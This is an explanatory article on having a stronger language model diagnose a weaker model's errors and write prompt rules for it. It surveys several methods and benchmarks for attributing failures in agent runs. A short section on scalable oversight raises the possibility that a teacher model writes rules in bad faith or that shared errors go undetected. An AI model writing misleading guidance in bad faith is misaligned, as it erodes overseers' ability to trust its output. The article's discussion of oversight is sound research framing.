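# Having a stronger language model diagnose a weaker model's errors and write rules for it

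## Two models, a set of failures and a list of written rules

Developers can improve a language model without retraining it by giving it rules written by another language model, usually a more capable one. The second model reads a collection of the first model's mistakes, works out why they happened and writes general rules meant to prevent them. The first model then reads those rules with every new task.

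The stronger model is the *teacher*, and the weaker model, which made the errors, is the *student*. A *diagnosis* is the teacher's written explanation of why the student failed. A *rule* is a general instruction in ordinary language, meant to prevent one kind of error on cases the student has not seen.

### What a prompt does

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Each token depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and on the prompt, which is the text available to the model at that point. In a chatbot, the prompt includes the user's message, the conversation so far and usually standing instructions from the developer. A person can change the prompt just by typing, without the further training that changing the weights requires.

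Researchers call the effect of prompt text on a model's behaviour *in-context learning*. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with a larger batch of examples, all without any change to its weights. Adding many examples often helped larger models more, so a weaker model may benefit less from written rules even though it makes more of the errors they are meant to fix.

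How can fixed weights give different behaviour? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out an answer for the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer mixes information from other tokens into the representation of the current one, and a second network then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W. Write *a* for the attention layer's output without the prompt text and *a′* for its output with that text. The prompt changes the product from W*a* to W*a′*. Leaving the prompt out and editing the matrix to W + ΔW would give the same product, if

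ΔW = W(*a′* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

since multiplying this ΔW by *a* gives W(*a′* − *a*), exactly the missing difference. For that token, then, adding text is equivalent to a small and very simple edit of the weights. (Blocks in real models also need a second, vector-shaped correction.) The computer never performs the edit. It differs from token to token, and it is gone once the prompt is gone. So text can do some of the work of training, though nothing in the algebra guarantees that a given sentence will have the effect its writer wanted.

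Models also differ in what they take from a prompt, so a student can have the right rule in its prompt and still not follow it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on prompts where a nearby example suggested one answer and the whole prompt implied another. About a third of the models preferred to copy the example, a few were undecided, and the rest preferred the answer consistent with the rule. Models that preferred the rule-consistent answer also tended to be more accurate.

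### What "stronger" means

The stronger model is the one that scores higher on the task at hand. Size is a poor guide. Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, reported that a model with 27 billion weights beat a predecessor with 397 billion on every major coding benchmark. It reported scores of 77.2 to 76.2 on a test of repairing software and 48.2 to 30.0 on a test of agents' skills.

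A single overall score can also mislead. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), the small Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 at its medium setting both scored 42 on a general index. On a test of factual knowledge and avoiding invented answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggests this pattern is general. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size, while reasoning ability per weight doubled about every three and a half months. A model could therefore teach the same student reasonably well in algebra but badly in pharmacology.

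### An invented example

In a made-up example, a student model keeps getting percentage problems wrong. One of these problems is to find the original price of a jacket that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The student adds 20% of $80, which is $16, to the $80 and answers $96. The right answer is $100, because 20% off $100 leaves $80.

The teacher sees the question, the student's working and the right answer. Its diagnosis might read: the student took the percentage of the reduced price, but the discount was a percentage of the original price. From this it writes a rule:

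> If a problem gives the amount after a percentage change and asks for the original amount, write the change as a decimal, negative for a decrease, and divide the final amount by 1 plus that decimal. Check the result by applying the percentage change to it.

The rule goes into the student's prompt, and the student tries a new problem, which is to find a town's population before it grew by 8% to 5,400. The old method gives 5,400 − 432 = 4,968, but following the rule gives 5,400 ÷ 1.08 = 5,000, which is correct because 5,000 plus 8% is 5,400.

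Even in this small example, the teacher can write a bad rule in several ways. "The answer is $100" would fix one question and no others. "Divide by 0.8" would fix every question about the price before a 20% discount, but not the one about the town. "In percentage problems, divide" is worse because it would make the student fail problems it already solves. Asked for the sale price of an $80 jacket at 20% off, the student would answer $100 instead of $64. The person running the procedure therefore needs a *validation set*, a group of problems kept out of the diagnosis and used to decide which rules to keep. It should include problems of the kind the student already solves.

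Real instructions to teachers are meant to prevent these faults. The prompt in *M2Note* (2026), a method for models that read images as well as text, requires rules that generalise and forbids merely rewriting the original questions. The teacher has to describe the type of situation without its names and numbers, give the root cause in at most 50 words, and set out a strategy, in "if, then" form where possible. It must also list one or two situations where the strategy should not apply. In the jacket example, one such situation would be a problem that already states the original price.

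In *Concept Distillation from Strong to Weak Models via Hypotheses-to-Theories Prompting*, Boateng, Becker and colleagues (2024) built a full method from much the same steps of finding failures, diagnosing them, writing rules and testing those rules.

### The older route: training the student

Knowledge distillation is a much older way to move ability from a teacher to a student. According to *KDFP* (2026), Bucilua and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to compress a large model into a small one, training the student on data that the teacher generated. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues instead trained the student to match the probability that the teacher assigned to each possible output.

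*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the common version for language models, in which the teacher answers a long list of queries and training then adjusts the student's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. In the percentage example, a developer would collect perhaps thousands of the teacher's worked solutions and train the student on them. If the training worked, the student would divide by 1.08 without being told to, and nobody could point to where in its weights the lesson is stored.

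Rule writing puts the lesson in the weaker model's prompt instead of changing its weights. Both methods can use the same teacher and the same training problems, but they store the result in different places, and most of the practical arguments for written rules follow from that difference.

### Why people write rules instead

The most obvious reason to write rules rather than train the model is that many of the best models are available only through an interface that accepts and returns text. An outside developer cannot train those models this way but can still write them a better prompt. The developer can also reuse that prompt with a different model later, which isn't possible with trained weights.

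Cost is a second reason, although the comparison is inexact. In *Universal Textual Teaching for LLMs*, Lu and Wang (2026) had a teacher condense what it knew and the student did not into a study guide of about 1,000 words, called a Primer. For a set of Olympiad mathematics problems, writing the guide took 1.6 hours and 281 model calls, only 70 of them to the teacher. Training the same student by distillation took from 1.2 hours on four graphics processors to 22 hours on eight, depending on which of four methods was used. Lu and Wang do not treat these costs as equivalent, because one is for text and the other is for hardware. A guide also lengthens every later request, which adds a recurring cost that trained weights do not have.

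The student scored 34.3% with no help, 55.2% after the best of the four training methods and 62.4% with the written guide. The training runs were light, with only 200 updates to small add-on modules and the rest of the model frozen, so the comparison doesn't show what longer or fuller training would have achieved. The scores also include problems used to write the guide. On the test problems that Lu and Wang held out, all chosen because the teacher had done better on them than the student, the guide raised the student's accuracy from 9.7% to 64.8%, so it also helped with new problems.

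For narrower tasks, *Prompt-Level Distillation* (Badhe and Shah, 2026) compares rules with fine-tuning, which here means further training on a teacher model's reasoning. On a task that asks whether a contract supports a given statement, rules from a Gemini teacher raised the score of the small model Gemma-3 4B from 0.67 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.76. On a logic exam, rules raised the score only from 0.67 to 0.70, and fine-tuning did not raise it. The student was about 25 times cheaper to run than the teacher and 80 times faster. Badhe and Shah also note that a developer who relies on fine-tuning has to retrain the student when the teacher improves or the subject matter changes.

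A person can read the rules, which is an advantage over a matrix of numbers. Badhe and Shah recommend their method for regulated fields such as law and finance because, they say, a human can verify all of the logic in the prompt. But a person can read a rule without knowing whether it is true. Lu and Wang print several of their Primers exactly as the models wrote them, and warn that the text may contain inaccurate statements. One entry explains how to construct the altitude of a tetrahedron from its six edges, which only a reader who knows some geometry could check.

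### Who checks the teacher?

So far the supervisor has been stronger than the model it supervises. Much AI safety research addresses concerns about the reverse case, in which the supervisor is weaker, and two terms from that research are relevant here.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform the supervisor on most of the skills a task requires. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues want labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable after models reach broadly human level (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). They study this through "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model with more knowledge than they have.

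*Weak-to-strong supervision* means training or guiding a stronger model with signals from a weaker one. Researchers hope the stronger model will outperform its supervisor instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes.

Neither describes a strong teacher correcting a weak student. The stronger model isn't always the teacher, either. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) notes that AI companies increasingly use weaker models as well as stronger ones as teachers in training. The teacher also needs oversight, because someone has to judge whether its diagnoses are right, whether its rules are sound, and whether it wrote them in good faith. If the teacher is also more capable than the people who use it, they face the problem that scalable oversight is meant to address.

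In the jacket example, part of the checking relied on an answer key. The key is *ground truth*, an answer known to be correct independently of both models. Without it, the obvious substitute is the teacher's own answer. If the teacher also answers that the jacket cost $96, the student's mistake counts as a success, and a rule that led the student to the correct answer of $100 would lower its score. *K2P* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that agreement with a teacher can reward the mistakes that teacher and student share.

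A fallible teacher can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues work through a simple case with two possible answers per question. Say the teacher is wrong on a fraction η of the questions, less than half, and that its errors have nothing to do with the student's. The student's expected agreement with the teacher is then

agreement = η + (1 − 2η) × accuracy

With η at 10%, a prompt that makes the student 60% accurate gives 58% agreement, and one that makes it 80% accurate gives 74%, so the better prompt still scores higher. This result depends on the two models' errors being unrelated, and models trained on similar text could easily get the same questions wrong.

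The loss from working without an answer key can be small. Zhang and colleagues had a teacher with 9 billion weights write prompts for two smaller students on four reasoning tasks, using no answer key to write or select the prompts. The prompts improved on the unaided student in seven of the eight student-task pairings, and on average came within half a percentage point of a method that did use the key. But the questions had short, definite answers, and the researchers did have a key, which they used afterwards to measure how well the prompts had worked. Without it they would have had only the agreement scores, which can be just as high when both models are wrong as when both are right.

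## From errors to rules, step by step

Boateng and colleagues developed Concept Distillation at Microsoft and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. It is meant for developers whose prompt works well on an expensive model but much worse on the cheaper one they want to switch to. The method keeps the prompt and adds rules to it.

### The algorithm

In plain notation, the procedure runs like this:

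```
Start with:  teacher T, student S, starting prompt p0,
             training examples D (each a question x and its right answer y)

rules = empty list

for each (x, y) in D:
    a = S's answer to x, using p0
    if a is wrong:
        ask T why a is wrong, showing it x, y, a and p0
        ask T for rules that would prevent the mistake
        add them to rules

for each rule in rules:
    test S with the rule added to p0
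    drop the rule if S does not pass

return p0 with the remaining rules added
```

Boateng and colleagues send the teacher only the student's wrong answers, because they want to avoid changing the student's behavior where it already does well. The starting prompt stays the same throughout the first loop, so a rule written for the third mistake can't prevent the fourth, and the teacher may write almost the same rule many times. Boateng and colleagues noticed that rules written for one mistake often corrected others too.

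The teacher handles each mistake in two calls. The first gives it the task, the student's prompt, the student's response, a correct answer and the result of the evaluation, and asks for a diagnosis, which is a list of reasons why the response failed. The second repeats most of that material, adds the reasons, and asks for general instructions that would make the student succeed at this task and related ones. Neither call checks whether the reasons are right, so a mistaken diagnosis goes straight into the request for rules.

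The teacher then reads the whole list of rules, merges those that mean the same thing and removes any that are too narrow. Next, the student answers questions similar to the one it got wrong, using a new prompt that lists the "key concepts to follow" before the original instructions. Boateng and colleagues recommend accepting the rules if the student gets at least 80% of these questions right. In their worked example, however, the student must get every question right, and the teacher writes new rules if it doesn't. They describe this trial as optional, although it is the only step that tests whether the student can use the rules.

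The trial has two weaknesses. If the teacher writes the similar questions instead of taking them from a validation set, it also supplies the answers, so there is no independent ground truth. And because the questions resemble the original mistake, they may not reveal errors the rule causes on other kinds of problems. For example, the bad rule "in percentage problems, divide" would pass a trial containing only problems that ask for the original price.

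### A worked case: database queries

Boateng and colleagues illustrate the steps with a chatbot that translates English requests into Cypher, a language for searching databases that store people, files and meetings as a network of linked items. The student, GPT-3.5, translates the first request correctly, so the procedure moves on to the second, "who are the devs I am meeting in 1:1s". This time the student's query doesn't match the one in the answer key. The teacher receives both queries, the request and the student's prompt, then explains what went wrong and proposes rules.

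Some of the rules from this project were very general, such as using only the entities and properties listed in the database's schema. Others were practical tips specific to the system. One was to compare text with a pattern that ignores capitalization, except when the attribute is a first name. Another showed how to write "yesterday" and "tomorrow" as date ranges. The teacher also replaced a person's name in an example query with a placeholder so that the student could apply the query to anyone.

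The rule about first names is a local convention that a capable model couldn't work out from general knowledge of Cypher. The teacher most likely got it from the correct queries it had been shown. A rule can therefore include facts from the answer key as well as draw on the teacher's own skill, and we can't tell from a rise in the student's score which of the two helped.

With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 got no queries about files or people right, while GPT-4 scored about 80% or better in every category. With the rules, GPT-3.5 reached about 76% on people and 95.65% on calendars, where it overtook GPT-4. A weaker model that fails every query in a category is probably repeating a few mistakes, and a short list of rules helps most in that case.

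### How well did it work?

The main experiments used GPT-4o as the teacher and five weaker models as students. The benchmarks included HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and Multi-Arith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Boateng and colleagues wrote the rules from training examples and measured accuracy on separate test examples. They also gave the HumanEval prompt written for GPT-3.5 to the other models unchanged.

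| Student | HumanEval, base prompt | HumanEval, own rules | HumanEval, GPT-3.5's rules | Multi-Arith, base prompt | Multi-Arith, own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.96 | – | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (Nous Research version) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

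Every student model improved on both benchmarks. For three of the four models that received borrowed rules, those rules worked about as well as the models' own rules, but Mixtral lost most of its gain. The borrowed rules even raised GPT-4's score from 0.90 to 0.94.

Conditions were favourable, though, because the teacher model, GPT-4o, scored 100% on HumanEval with the base prompt.

The evidence that Concept Distillation improves on other prompting methods is less convincing. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, beat it for Phi-3-mini on HumanEval and for Mistral-7B on Multi-Arith (0.72 to 0.67). Boateng and colleagues think the added rules confused these models on some unusual cases. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Claude 2.1 scored 0.84 with the rules and 0.86 with APE, a method in which a model drafts and rephrases prompts. The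 researchers suggest that the rules may have overloaded the prompt.

Where Concept Distillation beat the other methods by a wide margin, those methods had often made the student worse. GPT-3.5 scored 0.89 on Multi-Arith with the base prompt, 0.71 with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.63 with APE. On HumanEval, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.45 with chain-of-thought prompting. Such a large drop from asking the model to reason step by step suggests a fault in the prompt or the scoring, so beating that score is weak evidence for Concept Distillation.

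Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Mistral-7B's rise from 0.41 to 0.67 is 26 points, but the results table lists 20. Phi-3-mini's gain on HumanEval is 34 points in one place and 32 in another, and its base score is 0.48 in one experiment and 0.45 in the next. If the same model's score on the same benchmark can vary by three points, the smaller differences between methods may be noise.

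Mistral-7B's base score on HumanEval is the hardest to believe. It is 0.89, one point below GPT-4's in the same table, although Mistral-7B is a small model that solved only 41% of the arithmetic problems. Anyone relying on the HumanEval results should first compare the base scores with those the models' developers published, because an error in them would also change the gains.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these students and their teacher. The results are reasonable evidence that written rules helped models of that generation, but the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much rules would help current models.

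### A version with current models

In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) apply a similar procedure to newer models but choose the failures differently. Their students are small Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models that can answer at once or write out their reasoning first. The researchers run each student both ways and keep the cases where reasoning changed the result. The teacher sees a wrong answer and a right one from the same student, along with the reasoning and the task's correct answer.

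They also keep cases where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. The teacher uses these cases to write "guard" instructions, which warn against habits such as making unsupported assumptions or changing the required output format. Concept Distillation has no such step because its teacher sees only failures.

In one example, the student had to predict whether a short program would crash. The program checked whether each item in a list was less than zero, but the list contained text, and Python can't make that comparison. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed the student's mistake and suggested checking types before deciding whether a program will run. GPT-5.4 combined this with other suggestions into a short instruction to trace the program in order and find the first operation that fails. With that instruction, the student correctly predicted a crash in a new case.

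The data split is stricter than in Concept Distillation. Faisal and colleagues collect failures from about 70% of the examples, use 10% as a validation set to choose among three candidate prompts, and measure the result on the other 20%. If two candidates tie, they prefer the one that breaks fewer answers the student already had right. The original prompt isn't one of the candidates, so the procedure returns a new prompt even if all three do worse than the original on the validation set.

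### Other ways to run the loop

Three earlier methods differ in what the teacher sees and who checks its work. *Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) introduced TRAN, which collects rules while a model is in use. In *TPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people review the rules. *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RICP, which gives the student different advice for each question.

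| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Distillation | Question, right answer, student's answer and prompt | One list of rules | Teacher filters the list; student may try the rules on similar questions |
| TRAN | Question and right answer, one mistake at a time | Up to 100 "if, then" rules, three of them per question | Each rule must fix the mistake that prompted it |
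| TPD | Question and wrong answer | Revised instructions with extra worked examples | Teacher must recognise the error; people delete bad principles |
| RICP | Question, wrong reasoning and right answer | Shared principles, plus insights chosen for each question | Comparison with the answer key finds the mistakes; the advice itself gets no test |

In TRAN, the same model, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, answers the questions and writes the rules, without a stronger teacher. After a mistake, it explains the right answer, rewrites the explanation as rules, and tries the question again with each rule. If none of them works, the model looks for similar mistakes that it also failed to fix and tries to write a rule covering the group. A new rule replaces any old one that it duplicates or contradicts, and once the collection is full, TRAN deletes the least recently used rules.

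On BBQ-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, TRAN raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 91.6%, compared with 85.3% for step-by-step reasoning. On three text classification tasks, the gains were only 0.4 to 2 points. TRAN may have helped more on BBQ-Lite because the mistakes there were more alike. For example, when asked whether a daughter or a grandfather probably has an okay memory, the model picked the grandfather, but the right answer was that nobody could tell. One rule against judging from stereotypes covers many such questions.

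Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows a weakness in TRAN's check. They relabelled tweets so that any tweet with a hashtag counted as offensive, then left the model to work this out from its mistakes. Accuracy on the relabelled tweets rose only from 16.8% to 26.5%. One rule it wrote was that a *controversial* hashtag probably makes a text offensive, which is too narrow. When the researchers supplied the correct rule, accuracy passed 80%, so the model could follow the rule well enough but had trouble writing it. TRAN's check couldn't filter out the narrow rule, because such a rule can still fix the mistake it came from.

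Newer systems have the same problem. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) tested agents that update their own notes, and found that on tasks with hidden rules they often stored a list of exceptions instead of the general rule. When the rule was about airports in OPEC countries, for example, an agent might decide it was about airports in Africa. One method, ACE, passed 95% of the practice levels by listing exceptions.

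### What TPD's teacher leaves out

TPD uses GPT-4 to teach GPT-3.5. The teacher first writes instructions for a type of problem, with a few worked examples, and the student practises on a validation set. The researchers then remove the mistakes where the teacher agrees with the student's wrong answer, and the teacher explains the rest. This filter is sensible because the teacher receives the question and the wrong answer but not the right one, so it can't explain an error it doesn't detect. But it also means that the teacher derives no principles from the mistakes the two models share.

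The teacher writes principles from a sample of the remaining errors and then goes through the rest one by one. For each error, it decides whether the existing principles would have prevented the mistake and adds a new one only if they wouldn't have. This avoids much of the repetition in Concept Distillation, but it relies on the teacher to predict what would help the student. Human reviewers then delete any principles that are wrong or confusing.

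Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using the finished list of principles on five tasks. Pasting it into the prompt raised accuracy by 0 to 3 points. Asking the student to criticise and revise its answers using the principles lowered accuracy on every task, by 3 to 8 points, apparently because the student assumed its first answer was wrong and rewrote too much. The best approach was to have the teacher find the mistakes that broke the most principles and write corrected solutions as new examples. On Navigate, where the student must work out whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, this raised accuracy from 81.5% to 97.5%.

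That result doesn't show that principles work best as examples. The winning prompt had six worked examples and revised instructions, while the prompt without principles had three examples, and the researchers found that extra examples help in general. The list of principles may also have helped little on some tasks because it contained little specific guidance. For tracking the shapes of matrices, the principles named the exact functions to use, and the full method gained 9 points. For GSM8K, they included advice to use formulas that fit the problem, and the gain was less than 1 point. Wang and colleagues explain the small gain by saying that the student's mistakes came from missing factual knowledge, which general principles can't supply.

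### One list for everything, or rules for each question

Most of these methods eventually have to choose between giving the student every rule every time and selecting the rules that seem relevant to the question.

Badhe and Shah use a simpler method, a fixed list of rules in the student's standing instructions, which avoids the delay of a search. The teacher writes an instruction from each labelled example. Similar instructions are then grouped automatically, and each group is merged into one rule. The grouping discards instructions that resemble no others, so a lesson that appears only once can be lost. Badhe and Shah then run the student with the list and show the teacher its failures together with some successes, so that the teacher's fixes don't break cases the student already gets right. On the contract-reading task, this last step raised Gemma-3 4B's score from 0.81 to 0.83.

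A fixed list of rules becomes a problem as it grows. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* found that older rules became less precise as new ones were added. With the Dynamic Cheatsheet method, the share of cases the first rule didn't cover that the agent handled correctly fell from 99.4% to 77.5%. *RIMRULE* (2026), a method for agents that use software tools, selects which rules to supply because supplying all of them is inefficient and adds noise.

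RICP, for example, selects insights for each question. For every mistake, the teacher (GPT-4 Turbo) gives a short reason, such as "overlooking details", and several more specific insights. The system groups the mistakes by reason, and the teacher writes general principles from each group. When a new question comes in, the system finds the most similar past mistakes in each group, removes repetition among their insights and adds a few to the prompt. This last step doesn't use the teacher, so it adds little to the cost of each question.

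Sun and colleagues tested RICP with two students, seven benchmarks and five prompt styles. It raised accuracy in 67 of the 70 combinations, though the average gain for each style was only 1.0 to 4.3 points. Choosing insights by similarity worked better than choosing them at random, and random insights sometimes left the student worse off than no insights. Because irrelevant insights can do harm, a method that never tests its insights depends heavily on the search to find relevant ones. Sun and colleagues also say the teacher must be much more advanced than the student for the principles to work.

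How similar two questions look is an unreliable guide to whether they need the same rule. The jacket problem and the town problem call for the same calculation but share almost no words, so TRAN, which searches mainly by matching words, could easily miss the connection. *RIMRULE* tries to avoid this by translating both rules and requests into a common set of fields. It removes rules for tools the agent doesn't have and ranks the rest by meaning. Rules about breaking a task into parts remain candidates for every request, much as RICP always includes its general principles.

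Selecting rules doesn't remove the need to limit the collection. When Yang and colleagues let TRAN's collection grow without limit, accuracy on questions about disability fell from 88.2% to 83.7%, even though the model still saw only a few rules at a time. In a test of RICP, increasing the number of stored mistakes from 500 to 3,000 did not steadily improve results.

In *Artifact Distillation* (Ozdayi and Wadhwa, 2026), the weaker model selects which advice to use. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a bank of advice, with a short description of when to use each entry. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose entries by reading only the descriptions, then answered with the full text of those entries in its prompt. Its average score on four tasks rose from 0.580 to 0.651, while the cost per thousand questions rose from $4.40 to $7.70. All of the improvement came from two tasks, one about cutting up shapes and one about matching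 the columns of two tables.

Most of these methods routinely remove duplicates from the bank, but doing so cut Haiku's average gain from 0.071 to 0.039. In the table-matching task, the four entries Haiku had picked most often gave roughly the same advice. With three of them removed, Haiku more often picked entries that contradicted each other. The shorter bank also had fewer concrete examples. But Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with the shorter bank, so the right amount of repetition seems to depend on the student.

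Opus wrote this bank from its own attempts at the problems, without seeing any of Haiku's mistakes. Ozdayi and Wadhwa could therefore use the same advice for several students, but Opus had no information about what each one lacked. In a puzzle about sorting words into groups, the entry Haiku chose most often was to look for a hidden word that the others share. Haiku already did that in 87% of its answers without the advice, and its score didn't improve with it.

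## How accurately a model finds the cause of another's failure

The teacher bases its rules on a diagnosis, but most of the methods above include no check that the diagnosis is right. To diagnose an error, the teacher has to notice that an answer is wrong, find the step where the student went wrong, and name the cause.

Detecting an error is trivial with an answer key, because a program can compare $96 with $100 without working out any percentages. Without a key, a model may miss the error, which is why TPD discards mistakes its teacher doesn't recognise. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose corrections for 214 failed runs on maths problems. It produced them for only 141, partly because it sometimes concluded that nothing had gone wrong.

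The key helps much less with the other two tasks, because it gives the correct result but not the correct steps. Different errors can produce the same wrong answer. Later steps also tend to repeat an early error or react to it, so many of them look wrong. The jacket problem has only one line of working, so the mistake is easy to find. Mistakes are much harder to find in the work of an *agent*, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. The record of an agent's run, called a *trajectory*, includes its reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned, and can be dozens of steps long.

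A model can also write a fluent, plausible explanation of a failure without having found the cause. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, a team of agents had to look up when a train was due at Pompano Beach. The browsing agent had opened a data file, but GPT-4o concluded that the run failed because the agent had not found that file. When the researchers' system told the agent to open the file, it did so, and the run failed again.

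### Four sets of failed runs

Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. They label failed runs with the correct diagnosis and count how often a model's diagnosis matches. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the model picks the right agent in a team. Step-level accuracy is the share in which it picks the exact step, and cause-level accuracy is the share in which it picks the right type of error from a fixed list. The agent is usually the easiest to get right, because a team has few agents and the right agent may have taken the wrongly chosen step too.

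Who&When, from 2025, was the first benchmark of this kind. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 126 of them short (about 9 steps on average) and 58 long (about 29). People labelled the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step in each run, but not the cause of the failure. A step is decisive if correcting the agent's mistake there would have made the run succeed.

Its successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026), has 12,326 failed runs involving text, images and video. It replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injected an error, so the point where the failure began is known. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the labels cover the agent, the step and the type of failure.

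In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant from 220 failures that arose naturally in three agent systems. Who&When records only what each agent wrote, while TraceElephant also records what each agent was shown. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) built AgentErrata by taking successful runs of web-browsing and programming agents and introducing ten types of failure, such as repeating steps, stopping too early or ignoring an instruction. They checked all 303 resulting runs by hand.

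| Benchmark | Errors | Model | Agent | Step | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | Natural | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | – |
| Who&When, short runs | Natural | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | – |
| Who&When, long runs | Natural | Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 39% | – |
| Who&When, long runs | Natural | Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% | – |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Injected | Qwen2.5-14B | 59% | 62% | 14% |
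| TraceElephant | Natural | An agent that searches the log | 66% | 30% | – |
| AgentErrata | Injected | GPT-5.1, one prompt | – | 2% | 19% |
| AgentErrata | Injected | GPT-5.1 with AgentScope | – | 30% | 45% |

The Who&When figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol found the step in 51% of the short runs and 25% of the long ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 43% and 29%. Chen and colleagues put the early results on this benchmark at about 13%, so models have improved greatly. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026. Judging by the percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one long run changes a score by 3.6 points. Even with 126 failures, *CatchBench* found eight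 models too close together to rank with confidence.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for Who&When Pro. The cause score is an average over error types (macro-F1), not plain accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B is a small, old model, so its cause score of 14% is weak evidence of what a current teacher could do. It scored 62% at finding the faulty step, but the runs are so short that picking a step at random scores 31%. On TraceElephant, where random choice scores 9%, the same model found the step in 24% of runs.

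### What makes the step hard to find

When a model already knows that a run failed, giving it the right answer appears to help only a little in finding where the run went wrong. On TraceElephant, removing the answer lowered agent-level accuracy from 65.9% to 59.1% and step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%. On AgentErrata, GPT-5.1 with AgentScope did slightly better without the answer, finding the faulty step in 31% of runs instead of 30%.

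Letting the diagnosing model see what the agents saw mattered more. When Chen and colleagues hid each agent's input and the description of the system, accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%. This makes sense, because an agent that ignored a fact can write exactly the same thing as one that never received it. Among the models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well, and two smaller models did worse.

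Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans the work and directs the others. When the decisive error came in the first third of a run, the diagnosing model found it 8% of the time, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. This may be because a bad plan can do no visible damage until much later.

Long logs make the cause of a failure harder to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a small network on successful runs to flag unusual steps in failed ones. They then gave the diagnosing model only the most unusual fifth of the steps, with their immediate context. Across all of Who&When, this raised GPT-5's agent-level accuracy from 45% to 63% and its step-level accuracy from 16% to 30%. The best combination of methods reached 72% and 50%.

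With very long logs, the model may also stop looking too soon. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failures with a median log length of 286,000 tokens, and people labelled the cause of each. In one pass, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over three more turns, the researchers told each model to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't read. Claude's score rose to 0.61 and GPT-5.5's to 0.57, though asking GPT-5.5 only to reconsider worked just as well. On short logs, where little remained to read, the extra turns often made a model abandon a correct diagnosis.

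Scores are lowest on AgentErrata, which may be partly because models miscount steps. With one prompt, GPT-5.1 named the exact step in 2% to 4% of runs, but in a closely related test its answer was within three steps of the right one in 19%. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in Who&When's long logs and added a reminder of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's step-level accuracy rose from 6% to 24%.

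Bi and colleagues' own method, AgentScope, turns the run into a graph of steps instead of reading the whole log in a single pass. It checks separately for each of the ten failure types, then chooses the failure that best explains the outcome. This raised both scores considerably. The cause score is lenient, however, because a run counts as correct if the right type is among those the method predicts.

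### Injected errors can be too easy to spot

Injecting an error gives researchers a reliable label, but it can also leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent included in Who&When Pro. Finding its errors should require comparing steps. In one run, for example, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although according to an earlier step the book wasn't there.

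Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that looked at the words in one step at a time, so it couldn't compare steps. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in only 56% to 59% of runs on ALFAgent.

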